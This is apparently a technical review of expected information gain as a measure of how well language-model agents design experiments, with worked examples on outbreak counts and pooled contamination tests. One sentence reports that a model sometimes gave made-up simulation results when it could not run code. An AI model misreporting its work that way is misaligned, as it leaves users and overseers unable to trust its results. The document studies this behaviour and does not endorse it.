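# Can language-model agents design informative experiments? Expected information gain and its limits as a measure of scientific reasoning

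## Experiments, beliefs and the agents being tested

Experimental design is the branch of statistics for deciding which data to collect when every measurement takes time or money. Researchers have begun to give these decisions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To make them, a model has to work as an agent, which means that software runs it in a loop where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Most studies of how well agents do this use simulated laboratories, where experiments take little time or money and the tester already knows the answer the agent has to find.

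### An outbreak and ten counts

In one such laboratory, the agent is told that an infection is spreading through a healthy population. It can choose any time and ask how many people are infected then, and the simulator returns a count. After ten counts, the agent must predict the number infected at a new time. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave this task to GPT-4o and five other models. The outbreak comes from the literature on experimental design, where *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) used it to test a method for choosing four counting times in succession.

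The agent chooses a design, which here is a time, and the simulator returns an outcome, which here is the number of people infected by then. That number depends on an infection rate, θ, which the agent never sees. By time t each person has caught the infection with probability 1 − e^(−θt), so the infection spreads through the population faster when θ is higher. *Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models via Mutual Information* (Kleinegesse, Drovandi and Gutmann, 2020) uses the same model with 50 people, a convenient size for an example.

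The hypothesis space is the set of rates considered possible. Gandhi and colleagues allow any positive rate, but this example uses only four: 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. An agent with no reason to favour any of them gives each a probability of one quarter, and these probabilities are its prior. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, in bits, and is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over every probability p. Four equally likely rates have an entropy of 2 bits, eight would have 3, and certainty about one rate would have 0.

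If the agent counts at time 1 and finds 35 people infected, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probabilities the agent should now assign to the possible rates. The rule multiplies each rate's prior by the chance of finding exactly 35 infected if that rate were true, then divides the products by their sum so that they add up to 1.

| Infection rate | Prior | Chance of exactly 35 infected at time 1 | Posterior |
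|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00001 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.073 | 0.565 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.055 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

Entropy has fallen from 2 bits to about 1.06. The slowest and fastest rates are almost ruled out, and the remaining probability is split nearly evenly between 1 and 1.5. This posterior becomes the prior for the second count.

If the agent had looked at time 10 instead, it would very probably have found all 50 people infected. That outcome occurs 71% of the time under the slowest rate and more than 99% of the time under the other three, so seeing it barely helps to tell the rates apart. Even an agent that applied Bayes' rule perfectly would still have 1.99 of its original 2 bits of uncertainty. Kleinegesse and colleagues found the same pattern when they let the rate vary continuously. Very early counts tend to be 0 and very late ones 50, whatever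 the rate, and the informative times are around 1. They then took four counts near that time, each in a fresh simulated outbreak with a true rate of 1.5, and estimated the rate at 1.38, with a 95% interval from 1.13 to 1.62.

A language model keeps no table like the one above, so researchers who want to know its prior or posterior have to ask it for probabilities or calculate them from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. The resulting numbers may not be beliefs in any useful sense. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, checked whether such numbers obey the rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. When they asked a model related questions in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule. Within a single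 conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for the smaller Gemma 4. An agent that keeps its whole history in one conversation can therefore have something like a posterior, though it may not be the correct one.

### Choosing, updating and answering

In the outbreak run, the agent needs three separate skills. It must choose an informative time to observe, revise its beliefs after seeing the count, and give a final answer. Psychologists had already distinguished similar skills in people. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), Klahr and Dunbar taught adults to use an electronic device, then asked them to discover how an unfamiliar function on it worked. This meant forming hypotheses, running experiments and evaluating the results. In their first study, the 20 participants arrived at new hypotheses in two main ways. Some searched their memory,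 and others generalised from the results they had already seen.

A right answer is weak evidence of good experimenting, partly because an agent may have relied on memory. In *Autonomous Science Bench*, Wen and Liu (2026) built six tasks from published laboratory data, in which an agent orders batches of measurements on a fixed budget. One task asks for good magnetic alloys of iron, cobalt and nickel. While building it, they found that simply choosing the mixtures closest to the one the literature already recommends, without any experiments, picked out 39 of the 60 best alloys in the pool. They changed the scoring so that an agent must also find a second group of good alloys elsewhere. A language model has read much of that literature, so without this check, a tester would have credited the model with a discovery.

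The question may also be too easy. In the outbreak, anyone who predicts 50 infected at time 10 will nearly always be right, even without having learned the infection rate. GPT-4o's results in *BoxingGym* fit this reading. Gandhi and colleagues report errors on a scale where 0 is what a fixed average guess would achieve and lower is better. Over ten counts, GPT-4o's error in predicting the number infected fell from 0.54 to −1.06. In runs where the goal was to estimate the infection rate itself, its error rose from 0.13 to 1.64. That rise could be noise, since there were only five runs of each kind and the last figure has a standard error of 1.12, but the results give no evidence that GPT-4o learned the rate from ten counts.

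An agent can also be right by luck. If it sees 35 infected and immediately declares the rate to be 1.5, it has discarded a more probable hypothesis, but it will still be right about 43% of the time. Filbry and colleagues point out that, in general, a learner that jumps to a conclusion can beat an ideal one on a single run, and only an average over many runs shows that it is worse.

Conversely, an agent can choose an experiment well and then update its beliefs badly. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), GPT-4o began with a belief of 0.96 in the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it read some experimental evidence, its belief dropped to 0.51, while a Bayesian combination of the prior belief and the new evidence gave 0.74. The model had in effect discarded its prior belief. This example covers only one hypothesis and one model, which is now old. *BED-LLM* (2025),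 which used language models to gather information by asking questions, describes a different fault. When earlier answers were simply left in the conversation, the models often formed beliefs that contradicted those answers.

Filbry and colleagues tested updating on a larger scale. They invented worlds of fictional proteins, so that memory could not help, and gave each model the prior, the six available experiments and all the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule. Five openly available models had to state their beliefs without first working through the problem. By the end, all five gave the true protein a probability more than 0.3 lower than an ideal Bayesian learner did. Because the ideal learner picked its own experiments, that gap reflects both how well the models chose experiments and how well they updated on the results. The researchers therefore also computed what an ideal learner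 would believe after seeing exactly the results the model had seen. The models' beliefs were far from these too after a few experiments.

Much of this deficit disappears when the model can reason and run code. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 matched the ideal learner in the simpler protein worlds. In a harder version, the probabilities have no exact formula and need to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this need but could not run a simulation, and it sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could write and run Python code, the gap closed almost entirely. So updating need not be the weak point for an agent with reasoning and code, provided that someone has written down the probabilities for it.

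*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite of the first protein result. Its agents had five rounds of experiments to identify which of 20 reaction mechanisms was behind a chemical process. The weaker agents often updated their beliefs well but had more trouble using those beliefs to design an informative experiment or make a sharp prediction. However, after every round the simulator fitted all 20 mechanisms to the data and gave the agent a list of how well each one fitted. To update, these agents only had to read the list correctly, while agents in the protein worlds had to do the calculation themselves. How hard each skill looks depends heavily on how much of the work the environment does, and Kuroki and colleagues themselves call their evidence of a weakness in design tentative.

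Outside such settings, the agent is not given a likelihood, and the evidence on how it updates its beliefs is harder to interpret. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, had a language model label the steps in agents' written records across eight scientific domains. In 68% of the records, the agent gathered a piece of evidence and went on without using it. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found no sign that agents cling to their initial beliefs, most of which seem to be overwritten by the first results. The two findings are compatible, since an agent may accept its first result uncritically and ignore later ones, but they suggest different fixes.

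### Why score the choice itself

In *ChemDeduce*, Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models an unlabelled sample in a simulated laboratory and let each model request tests until it was ready to name the substance. Across 200 chemicals, the models' accuracy ranged from 23.83% to 67.33%. A model could score low because it ordered useless tests, misread the results of good ones or stopped too early, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these causes. Cai and colleagues therefore used a language model to grade the quality of the experiments, the interpretation of the observations and the sufficiency of the evidence separately. These grades are useful, but they depend on another model's judgement.

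The results an agent finds also do not show how well it chose its experiments. Wen and Liu grade each agent on the good designs it measured and on how well it can rank designs it has not measured. In a task on biological sensors, a simple tally that did not use its own measurements found enough good variants to pass the first test but failed the second. In a task on chemical reaction conditions, a procedure with access to every outcome selected the 192 measurements. It found more than twice the required number of top conditions, but the simple predictor fitted to those results still failed the second test, so measurements that return excellent results may be poor ones to learn from. The best of ten agents passed both tests in only 72% of its trials.

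Researchers wanted to score the experiment itself, independently of its outcome and of how the agent interpreted it. Statisticians already had a candidate in expected information gain, the average fall in entropy that a design should produce, computed before anyone knows the outcome. In the outbreak example, counting at time 1 scores high and counting at time 10 scores almost zero. Gandhi and colleagues adopted the measure for *BoxingGym*, and one of their results shows why a separate score is useful. Qwen2.5-32B predicted well in some environments but chose less informative experiments than its predictions would suggest.

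The outbreak example shows two problems with the score. First, time 1 is close to the best first choice, but many people would also name it without thinking, so an agent could score well without knowing why it is a good choice. Second, the tester supplies the hypothesis space and prior used to compute the score. An agent that considers other possibilities, such as unreliable case reporting, might sensibly count cases twice at the same time point and lose marks for it.

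The first question is how well language-model agents choose experiments. The second is whether a high score reflects good experimenting, or could come from prior knowledge, luck, or the way the tester built the score. Simulators that score agents directly mainly help answer the first question, as do rule-finding games that compare agents with people and an ideal experimenter. Theory mainly helps answer the second. Further evidence comes from controlled tests that alter the results an agent receives, from judges who read what agents write before they act, and from attempts to train or guide agents to gain more information.

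## What expected information gain measures and how it is computed

Lindley (1956) applied Claude Shannon's information theory to experiments in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. Lindley's measure needs a prior over whatever the experiment is about. It was meant for experiments run to gain knowledge about the world rather than to help reach a decision.

Later statisticians treated information as one goal among several. Chaloner and Verdinelli (1995), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe every design problem as a decision. The experimenter assigns a value to each possible result, averages that value over everything still unknown, and picks the design with the highest average. The value can reflect information or accurate prediction, and the best design for estimating a quantity is not always the best for predicting future results. Theory was then well ahead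 of practice, and apart from one 1993 publication, they knew of no case in which anyone had formally used Bayesian ideas to design a real scientific experiment before running it. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in their review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, point to uses in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering. By then, expected information gain (EIG) had become the usual objective.

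### Eight samples and one contaminant

Suppose that exactly one of eight water samples is contaminated, and each is equally likely to be. A laboratory can pool water from any of the samples and test the pool. The test is positive if the pool includes the contaminated sample and negative otherwise. There are eight hypotheses, one for each sample. The design is the choice of samples to pool, and the outcome is the test result. The initial uncertainty is 3 bits.

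The information gain from a particular result is the fall in entropy from prior to posterior, and EIG averages that gain over the possible results, weighted by how probable each one is:

EIG(d) = H[p(θ)] − Σ p(y | d) × H[p(θ | y, d)]

Here θ is the unknown hypothesis, d the design, y the outcome and H the entropy. The sum runs over all outcomes, and p(y | d) is the probability of outcome y under design d, averaged over the prior.

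If the laboratory pools four samples, four candidates remain whatever the result, so uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2, a gain of 1 bit. If it tests one sample alone, a positive result, which has a probability of 1/8, leaves one candidate and gains all 3 bits. A negative result leaves seven candidates, with an entropy of 2.807 bits, and gains only 0.193 bits. The expected gain from testing one sample is therefore 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.193, or 0.544 bits.

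| Samples in the pool | Chance of a positive | Gain if positive (bits) | Gain if negative (bits) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.193 | 0.544 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.415 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1.415 | 0.678 | 0.954 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between the first and last rows affects how often a laboratory finds the contaminated sample. A laboratory that halves the remaining candidates with each test always finds it in three tests. One that tests three samples individually finds it in three cases out of eight. In the other five cases it has to guess among the five untested samples and is right one time in five, so it succeeds half the time overall.

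EIG depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If the only question is whether sample 1 is the contaminated one, the initial uncertainty is 0.544 bits, and testing sample 1 alone removes all of it. Testing a pool of four that includes sample 1 now has an EIG of only 0.138 bits. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* notes that EIG can be defined for almost any quantity, including future predictions or the location of a function's maximum. Anyone scoring an agent must therefore first decide which quantity the agent was supposed to learn about.

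### Expected gain and realised gain

Testing one sample alone has an EIG of 0.544 bits, but the realised gain is either 3 bits or 0.193 bits. Expected gain is a property of the design, whereas realised gain also depends on the test result.

Realised gain on a single run is a poor guide to the quality of a choice. One time in eight, testing one sample alone gains three times as much as testing the pool of four, and an observer who saw only that run would prefer the worse design. Averaging over runs helps only slowly. If an agent tests one sample alone in each of five independent runs, its average realised gain will still exceed 1 bit about 12% of the time, because two hits are enough. EIG doesn't depend on the outcome of the test, so this agent scores 0.544 bits whether or not it hits. However, an agent that picks its pool at random can still score the full 1 bit by chance.

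### The same quantity, calculated from the outcome

EIG has a second form, which is often easier to compute. It follows from Bayes' rule, written as a ratio:

p(θ | y, d) / p(θ) = p(y | θ, d) / p(y | d)

Take the logarithm of both sides, then average over pairs of hypothesis and outcome drawn from the generative model:

average of [log p(θ | y, d) − log p(θ)] = average of [log p(y | θ, d) − log p(y | d)]

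Entropy is the average of minus the log probability. The left side is therefore the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior, which is the definition given above. The right side is the entropy of the outcome minus the entropy the outcome would still have, on average, if someone revealed the true hypothesis:

EIG(d) = H[p(y | d)] − average over θ of H[p(y | θ, d)]

An experiment has a high EIG when the experimenter cannot predict the result now but could if they knew the truth. With an error-free test, anyone who knew which sample was contaminated could predict every result, so the last term is zero and EIG is just the entropy of the result. For the pool of four, this is the entropy of a fair coin, 1 bit. For one sample tested alone, it is the entropy of an event with a probability of one in eight, again 0.544 bits. No yes/no test can have an EIG above 1 bit, because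 the entropy of two outcomes cannot exceed that.

Both terms matter when tests can give wrong results. If each result is wrong 10% of the time, positive and negative are still equally likely for the pool of four, so the first term stays at 1 bit. But someone who knew which sample was contaminated would still be uncertain about the result, by 0.469 bits, so the EIG falls to 0.531 bits. The EIG of testing one sample alone falls from 0.544 to 0.253 bits. Tossing a coin has an EIG of zero even though its result is completely unpredictable, because knowing which sample is contaminated would not help predict it.

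Much the same applies to questions in ordinary language. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) estimates these two terms to score questions in Twenty Questions, a game in which a player has to identify a hidden object or animal. "Is it cute?", an example discussed in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026), may divide the candidates well, but it scores lower because, as with a faulty test, its answer remains uncertain even when the animal is known. "Is it a mammal?" has a clear answer for nearly every animal, but its EIG is close to zero if the scorer's list contains only mammals.

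Noisy tests also show that realised gain can have more than one meaning. Suppose the laboratory pools four samples, using the test that errs 10% of the time. A positive result raises the probability from 0.125 to 0.225 for each pooled sample and lowers it to 0.025 for each of the others. A negative result does the reverse. Entropy falls by 0.531 bits either way, even when the result points to the wrong four samples.

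Kriz and colleagues use another definition, which requires knowing the true hypothesis. They divide the outcome's probability under the true hypothesis by its probability under the current beliefs, then take the logarithm. This equals the change in the log probability of the true hypothesis. In the example it is +0.848 bits when the result is correct and −2.322 bits when it is wrong, and the average is again 0.531 bits. The two definitions agree on average, but on a single run a misleading result counts as progress under the first and as a large loss under this one. Reports of realised gain therefore need to specify the definition used.

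### Several experiments in a row

Each posterior serves as the prior for the next experiment, and the scorer uses it to compute the next design's EIG. In the outbreak example, if an error-free pool of four tests positive, the best second test contains two of those four samples. The laboratory has ruled out the other four samples, so they no longer affect the calculation.

When information gain is measured as the drop in entropy, the gains from successive results add up. Write H₀ for the initial entropy and H₁, H₂ and H₃ for the entropy after each of three results. The gains are H₀ − H₁, H₁ − H₂ and H₂ − H₃, and their sum is H₀ − H₃ because the intermediate terms cancel. This holds for every run, so it also holds for the average over runs. *Deep Adaptive Design* extends this to any rule for choosing experiments. The rule's total EIG is the expected sum of the EIGs of its successive choices,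 each computed from the beliefs held when that choice is made.

Three halvings gain 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits in total. Testing three samples individually has expected gains of 0.544, 0.518 and 0.488 bits, which add up to 1.549. Calculating from the final uncertainty gives the same total. Five candidates remain in five-eighths of the runs, with an entropy of 2.322 bits, and no uncertainty remains in the rest. The average remaining entropy is therefore 1.451 bits, and 3 − 1.451 = 1.549. Later tests are worth more when they are needed. After one negative result, for example, testing another sample alone has an EIG of 0.592 bits. The second test's average over all runs is lower, at 0.518 bits, because the first test has already removed all uncertainty in one run out of eight.

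Additivity lets a tester judge a whole run by summing the scores of its steps. Choosing the highest-scoring experiment at each step may not give the highest total, because some experiments are useful mainly for making later ones more informative.

The sum is also correct only if the scorer updates the prior after each test. Suppose an agent pools samples 1 to 4, then repeats the same error-free test twice. The first test provides 1 bit and the repeats provide none, because their results are already certain. But a scorer that keeps using the original prior gives each test 1 bit. The agent then scores 3 bits, the same as an agent that found the contaminated sample, even though four candidates remain. This happens because EIG is an average over possible outcomes, and a scorer that never updates includes outcomes that earlier results have ruled out. Gandhi and colleagues specify that in *BoxingGym*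 the posterior replaces the prior when an agent runs several experiments.

Repeating a test that can err has some value, but calculating that value correctly requires an updated prior. Suppose the pool of samples 1 to 4 tests positive and the test errs 10% of the time, so the probability that the contaminated sample is in that pool is now 0.9. Repeating the test has an EIG of 0.211 bits, while testing a fresh pool containing two of those samples and two of the others has an EIG of 0.531 bits. A scorer using the original prior would give both designs 0.531 bits. If the repeat comes back negative, the two results cancel and the laboratory is back at 3 bits of uncertainty. The realised gain from the repeat is then −0.531 bits, although the EIG of a design is never negative.

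These calculations use the scorer's posterior, which may differ from the agent's. An agent that misread or ignored the first result might have good reason, given its own beliefs, to repeat the test, but it would score close to zero for doing so. So from the second experiment onwards, EIG does not completely isolate the choice of experiment, because a low score can also come from an error in updating.

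How much an experimenter gains by reacting to results varies with the problem. For the eight samples with an error-free test, there is no gain, because the laboratory can fix three pools in advance (such as samples 1, 2, 3 and 4, samples 1, 2, 5 and 6, and samples 1, 3, 5 and 7) and each sample produces its own pattern of three results. For the outbreak example, *Deep Adaptive Design* reports a total EIG of 2.023 when four counting times are fixed in advance and 2.113 when a trained network chooses each time after seeing the earlier counts. (These and other figures from that paper use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.) An agent that ignored its results could therefore come close to the best available score in the outbreak example if it started with a good set of times.

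### Estimating the measure by simulation

With eight hypotheses and two outcomes, anyone can work out EIG exactly. In other problems the hypotheses form a continuous range, as infection rates do, and the outcomes may too. The difficult quantity is then p(y | d), the probability of an outcome averaged over every hypothesis, because there is usually no formula for it and its value is different for each outcome. Researchers often estimate EIG with a procedure called nested Monte Carlo:

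1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior and simulate an outcome of the design under it.
2. Calculate the probability of that outcome under the hypothesis that produced it.
3. Draw M new hypotheses from the prior, calculate the probability of the same outcome under each, and average these probabilities. The average is an estimate of p(y | d).
4. Divide the result of step 2 by the result of step 3 and take the logarithm.
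5. Repeat the whole procedure N times and average the logarithms.

The procedure is nested because step 3 runs a simulation inside each round of a larger one. Gandhi and colleagues chose it for *BoxingGym* because it is simple to program and its estimate approaches the true EIG as both N and M grow.

With a limited number of draws, however, the estimated EIG is too high on average. Step 3 gives unbiased estimates of p(y | d), meaning that they average out to the true value over many repetitions. But the average of their logs is below the log of the true value, because the logarithm falls more for an estimate that is too low than it rises for one that is too high by the same amount. Step 4 has p(y | d) in the denominator, so underestimating its log makes the estimated EIG too high.

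The effect is large for the pool of four with 10% errors, where the true p(y | d) is 0.5. If M is 1, the single new hypothesis gives the outcome a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, equally often. These probabilities average 0.5, but their base-2 logarithms, −0.152 and −3.322, average −1.737 instead of −1. The estimated EIG is then 1.268 bits on average, more than double the true 0.531 and more than any yes/no test can provide. The error also varies between designs, so a small M can distort comparisons between experiments as well as their individual scores. For one sample tested alone, the same procedure gives about 0.555 bits instead of 0.253, an error of 0.30 bits compared with 0.74 for the pool.

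Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, prove that this kind of bias arises whenever an estimate with random error is put through a strictly curved function such as the logarithm. They also show that increasing the number of rounds, N, without increasing M reduces the random variation between runs but leaves the bias, so the estimate converges to a wrong value. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N + 1/M², while the number of calculations grows with N × M. It is then efficient, as N grows, to increase M in proportion to the square root of N. Scoring one design with 10,000 rounds and 100 new hypotheses per round would take about a million probability calculations.

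A tester can often avoid the nesting. When there are only a few possible outcomes, the tester can calculate the probability of each under a common set of sampled hypotheses and put the results into the second form of EIG. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* shows that the squared error of this method falls in proportion to 1/N. Hartmann and colleagues use it for yes/no questions. Kriz and colleagues go further by fixing a list of 200 animals and allowing three answers (yes, no and maybe). They can then calculate the EIG over the list directly, given answer probabilities from another language model. Their figure is exact for the list, but a player may be thinking of an animal that is not on it. For harder cases, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* describes several alternatives, including ways of combining estimates with different values of M so that the bias cancels entirely.

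### A bound that errs on the low side

A small change to step 3 turns the overestimate into an underestimate. The hypothesis that generated the outcome joins the average, alongside L new ones drawn from the prior. *Deep Adaptive Design* applies this to a whole sequence of experiments and calls the result sequential prior contrastive estimation, or sPCE:

sPCE = average of log [ p(h | θ₀) / ((p(h | θ₀) + p(h | θ₁) + … + p(h | θ_L)) / (L + 1)) ]

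In this formula, h is the full record of designs and outcomes, θ₀ is the hypothesis that generated it, and θ₁ to θ_L are the new draws, called contrastive samples. For a single experiment, h is one design and its outcome.

The formula can be pictured as a police line-up in which the true hypothesis stands among L others drawn at random. sPCE measures how much the experimental record helps to pick it out. Without the record, each of the L + 1 members is equally likely to be the true one, so the uncertainty is log(L + 1). The record cannot remove more uncertainty than there was, so sPCE can never exceed log(L + 1). The formula's denominator also implies this limit. It includes p(h | θ₀)/(L + 1), so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most L + 1.

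The line-up also shows why sPCE is a lower bound on EIG. The record depends only on the true hypothesis, so it can't contain more information about that hypothesis's position in the line-up than about the hypothesis itself. It may contain less, for instance when a contrastive sample is identical to the true hypothesis and nothing can separate the two. The gap between sPCE and EIG shrinks in proportion to 1/L as the line-up grows.

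The next table shows the average of each estimate for the pool of four with 10% errors, where the true EIG is 0.531 bits.

| New hypotheses drawn (M or L) | Nested Monte Carlo (bits) | sPCE (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.268 | 0.266 |
| 10 | 0.582 | 0.488 |
| 100 | 0.536 | 0.526 |

Calculating both gives a range around the true value, although each reported figure has some random error from the simulation. When the range is narrow, a tester knows they have drawn enough hypotheses.

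The limit on sPCE matters when experiments are very informative. Three error-free halvings of the eight samples have a total EIG of 3 bits. With three contrastive samples, sPCE cannot exceed 2 bits. With seven, the limit is exactly 3 bits, but the average is only about 2.25 because the contrastive samples often repeat the true hypothesis. Nested Monte Carlo can instead overestimate the EIG. With seven new hypotheses, there is a 39% chance that none of them is the contaminated sample. All seven then give the record a probability of zero, step 4 divides by zero, and the estimate is infinite. Partly for this reason, *Deep Adaptive Design* trains its network on the lower bound and keeps the upper bound for evaluation.

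Its results also show that the range widens as experimenters improve. In one task, an experimenter takes 30 measurements to locate two hidden sources of a signal. The bounds on total EIG are 8.303 and 8.322 for measurements at random places, and 10.926 and 12.382 for the trained network. Few hypotheses fit a highly informative set of results, so random draws from the prior seldom include one, and both estimates become less accurate. The ranking is still clear here because the network's lower bound is well above the upper bound for random measurement. But two very good experimenters could have overlapping ranges, and a tester would then need many more draws, or draws concentrated on the hypotheses that fit the results, to tell which was better.

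## What the theory itself says the measure leaves out

More simulation makes an estimate of EIG more accurate, but even the exact value measures only what an experiment is worth to someone who holds a particular prior, wants to know a particular thing and trusts the model behind the calculation. EIG is exactly the right measure for that person, and the proof of this also helps show when it is not.

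### The case for the measure

Suppose the laboratory with eight water samples must publish the probability that each one is contaminated. Someone then reveals the contaminated sample and scores the laboratory by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that sample. Before any test, the laboratory gives each sample 1/8 and would score log₂(1/8), or −3. After an error-free test of a pool of four, it gives each of the four remaining candidates 1/4 and scores −2, an improvement of 1. Testing one sample alone improves the score by 0.544 on average. These average improvements are the EIGs of the two tests.

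Scientists seldom have a clear idea of the utility, or value, of their results, which makes it hard to choose experiments by utility. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, therefore treated the reporting of beliefs as the decision. He proved that, if the score for a report meets certain conditions, the expected gain in utility from an experiment is proportional to its expected information gain (EIG). An online essay with the same title sets out the steps. The scientist reports a probability distribution q and receives a score once the true hypothesis, θ, is known. The score must be strictly proper, meaning that only an honest report of one's beliefs earns the highest expected score, and local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the true hypothesis. Any reasonably smooth score that meets both conditions has the form A log q(θ) + B(θ), where A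 is a constant and B does not depend on the report. On average, B cancels out of the improvement in score that an experiment brings, leaving A times the EIG.

The essay concedes that locality is harder to justify than honesty. In the outbreak example, where the true infection rate is 1.5, a local score treats probability placed on 1.4 as no better than probability placed on 0.5, though someone planning hospital beds would consider the error at 0.5 worse.

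Other scores lead to other measures of information. DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* defines the information in an experiment as the expected gain in utility from seeing its result, for whatever decision follows. If the decision is an estimate penalized by its squared error, the information is the expected fall in variance. If the task is to name one hypothesis, scoring one point if right and none if wrong, the information is the expected rise in the highest probability assigned to any hypothesis. All these measures add up over successive experiments on average, so additivity does not single out EIG, although statisticians had thought it did.

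The choice of score can change the ranking of experiments. If the laboratory has one test and must then name a sample, it will be right a quarter of the time whether it pools four samples or tests one alone. After pooling four, it guesses among four candidates. After testing one of the eight alone, it is certain one time in eight and otherwise guesses among seven, and 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/7 is also 1/4. The pool has a higher EIG, but this helps only if the laboratory can run a second test. An agent that must give a single answer at the end of a short run is in much the same position, so scoring it by EIG assumes a different task from the one it was given.

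### Whose prior

Suppose an agent is 90% confident that sample 3 is the contaminated one and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining seven. The best test given its beliefs is to check sample 3 alone, but a scorer that uses a uniform prior would rate a different test higher.

| Error-free test | EIG under the agent's prior (bits) | EIG under a uniform prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 3 alone | 0.469 | 0.544 |
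| Sample 3 pooled with three others | 0.316 | 1 |

Testing sample 3 alone is a good experiment according to one column and little better than a guess according to the other. Which column is right depends on where the 90% came from. If the agent knows that sample 3 was taken beside a leaking pipe, and such judgements are right nine times in ten, the test will usually settle the matter at once. If the agent picked a favourite for no good reason, the test has one chance in eight of doing so. The design is the same in both cases, so no score based on the design and a fixed prior can distinguish them. Using the agent's own prior does not help either, because the agent with the unfounded favourite would then get full marks.

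In the same example, a negative test on sample 3 raises the agent's entropy from 0.750 bits to 2.807, so the realised gain is −2.058 bits even though the agent has discovered that its favourite was wrong. DeGroot argues that data never contain negative information, and that a result which spreads out someone's beliefs is a sign that the prior was misleading. For the logarithmic score, DeGroot's measure of the information in a result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of posterior over prior, averaged over the posterior. It is 3.322 bits for the negative result and 0.152 for a positive one. Weighted by the probabilities the agent gave these results, one in ten and nine in ten, the average is 0.469 bits. Realised gain has the same average, so the EIG is unchanged and the two measures differ only in the values they assign to individual results.

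However, a large shift in belief is not evidence of a good experiment. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (*Knowing what to know*, 2023) studied adaptive psychological tests, in which a program picks each question by its EIG and uses the same prior for every participant. They distinguish the prior the experimenter specifies from the true distribution in the population. EIG is the average gain over many participants only if the two match. Otherwise, the average shift in belief has to be calculated from the results that actually occur.

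For the agent with the unfounded favourite, negative results actually occur seven times in eight, so its beliefs shift by 2.926 bits on average, six times what it expected. Sloman and colleagues split this average shift into three parts. One is the variability of the real results, here 0.544 bits. Another, which they call surprisal, measures how far the expected results differ from the real ones. It is 2.382 bits here, so most of what this agent learns is that its initial beliefs were wrong. The third part is zero when tests are free of error.

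One example is an ability test with a prior centred on people of average ability. If the participants are much more able, the question with the highest EIG yields far less information than predicted. If they are much less able, it yields far more, because their answers are closer to random and more of them are wrong than the prior implied.

In their simulations, choosing questions by EIG still found the right parameter value faster than other methods when the prior was wrong. They expected spread-out priors to cope best, since data can soon outweigh them. That supports the uniform prior as a default for an experimenter who knows little, but it doesn't make that prior a fair standard for judging an agent that knows more. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, observes that statisticians have studied how sensitive designs are to the prior much less than how sensitive conclusions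 are.

Some experiments can be compared without a prior. Lindley's original paper did this for certain pairs, and DeGroot cites a general condition. If an experimenter could imitate the results of experiment Y by discarding detail from the results of experiment X or adding noise to them, then X is at least as informative as Y for every prior and every utility. An error-free test of a pool is therefore better than a test of the same pool that errs 10% of the time, because randomly flipping a tenth of the accurate results reproduces the faulty test. An agent that chose the faulty test at the same price would be making a mistake whatever it believed. The two tests in the table cannot be ranked this way, since each wins under one of the priors. A tester could therefore separate choices that are bad under any beliefs from those that are bad only under the tester's own.

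### Which unknown

Suppose the laboratory also does not know the concentration of the contaminant, which could be any of 16 levels with equal probability. Mixing water from all eight samples and measuring the mixture precisely would give 4 bits of information by revealing the concentration, but would not show which sample is contaminated. Pooling four samples for a yes/no test gives 1 bit. If the score counts information about both unknowns, the mixture scores four times as high as the pooled test, even if the laboratory only wants to find the contaminated sample. In that case, the concentration is a nuisance parameter, an unknown that affects the results but is not of interest. Calculating EIG for the identity of the sample alone gives the mixture a score of zero.

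This repair is harder to apply when the goal is prediction, because no single parameter is the target. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows how much of the information gained can be irrelevant to the prediction. In its example, an experimenter wants to predict the height of an unknown smooth curve between 0 and 1, but takes M noisy measurements at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². When M is large, these points are so far apart that each measurement is almost independent of the others and adds about half a bit of information about the curve as a whole. As M increases, the total grows without limit, but the information about the curve between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

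They propose expected predictive information gain (EPIG) instead. The experimenter specifies which inputs future predictions will concern. EPIG is the expected fall in the entropy of a prediction, averaged over inputs drawn from that distribution:

EPIG(x) = average over x\* and y of { H[p(y\* | x\*)] − H[p(y\* | x\*, x, y)] }

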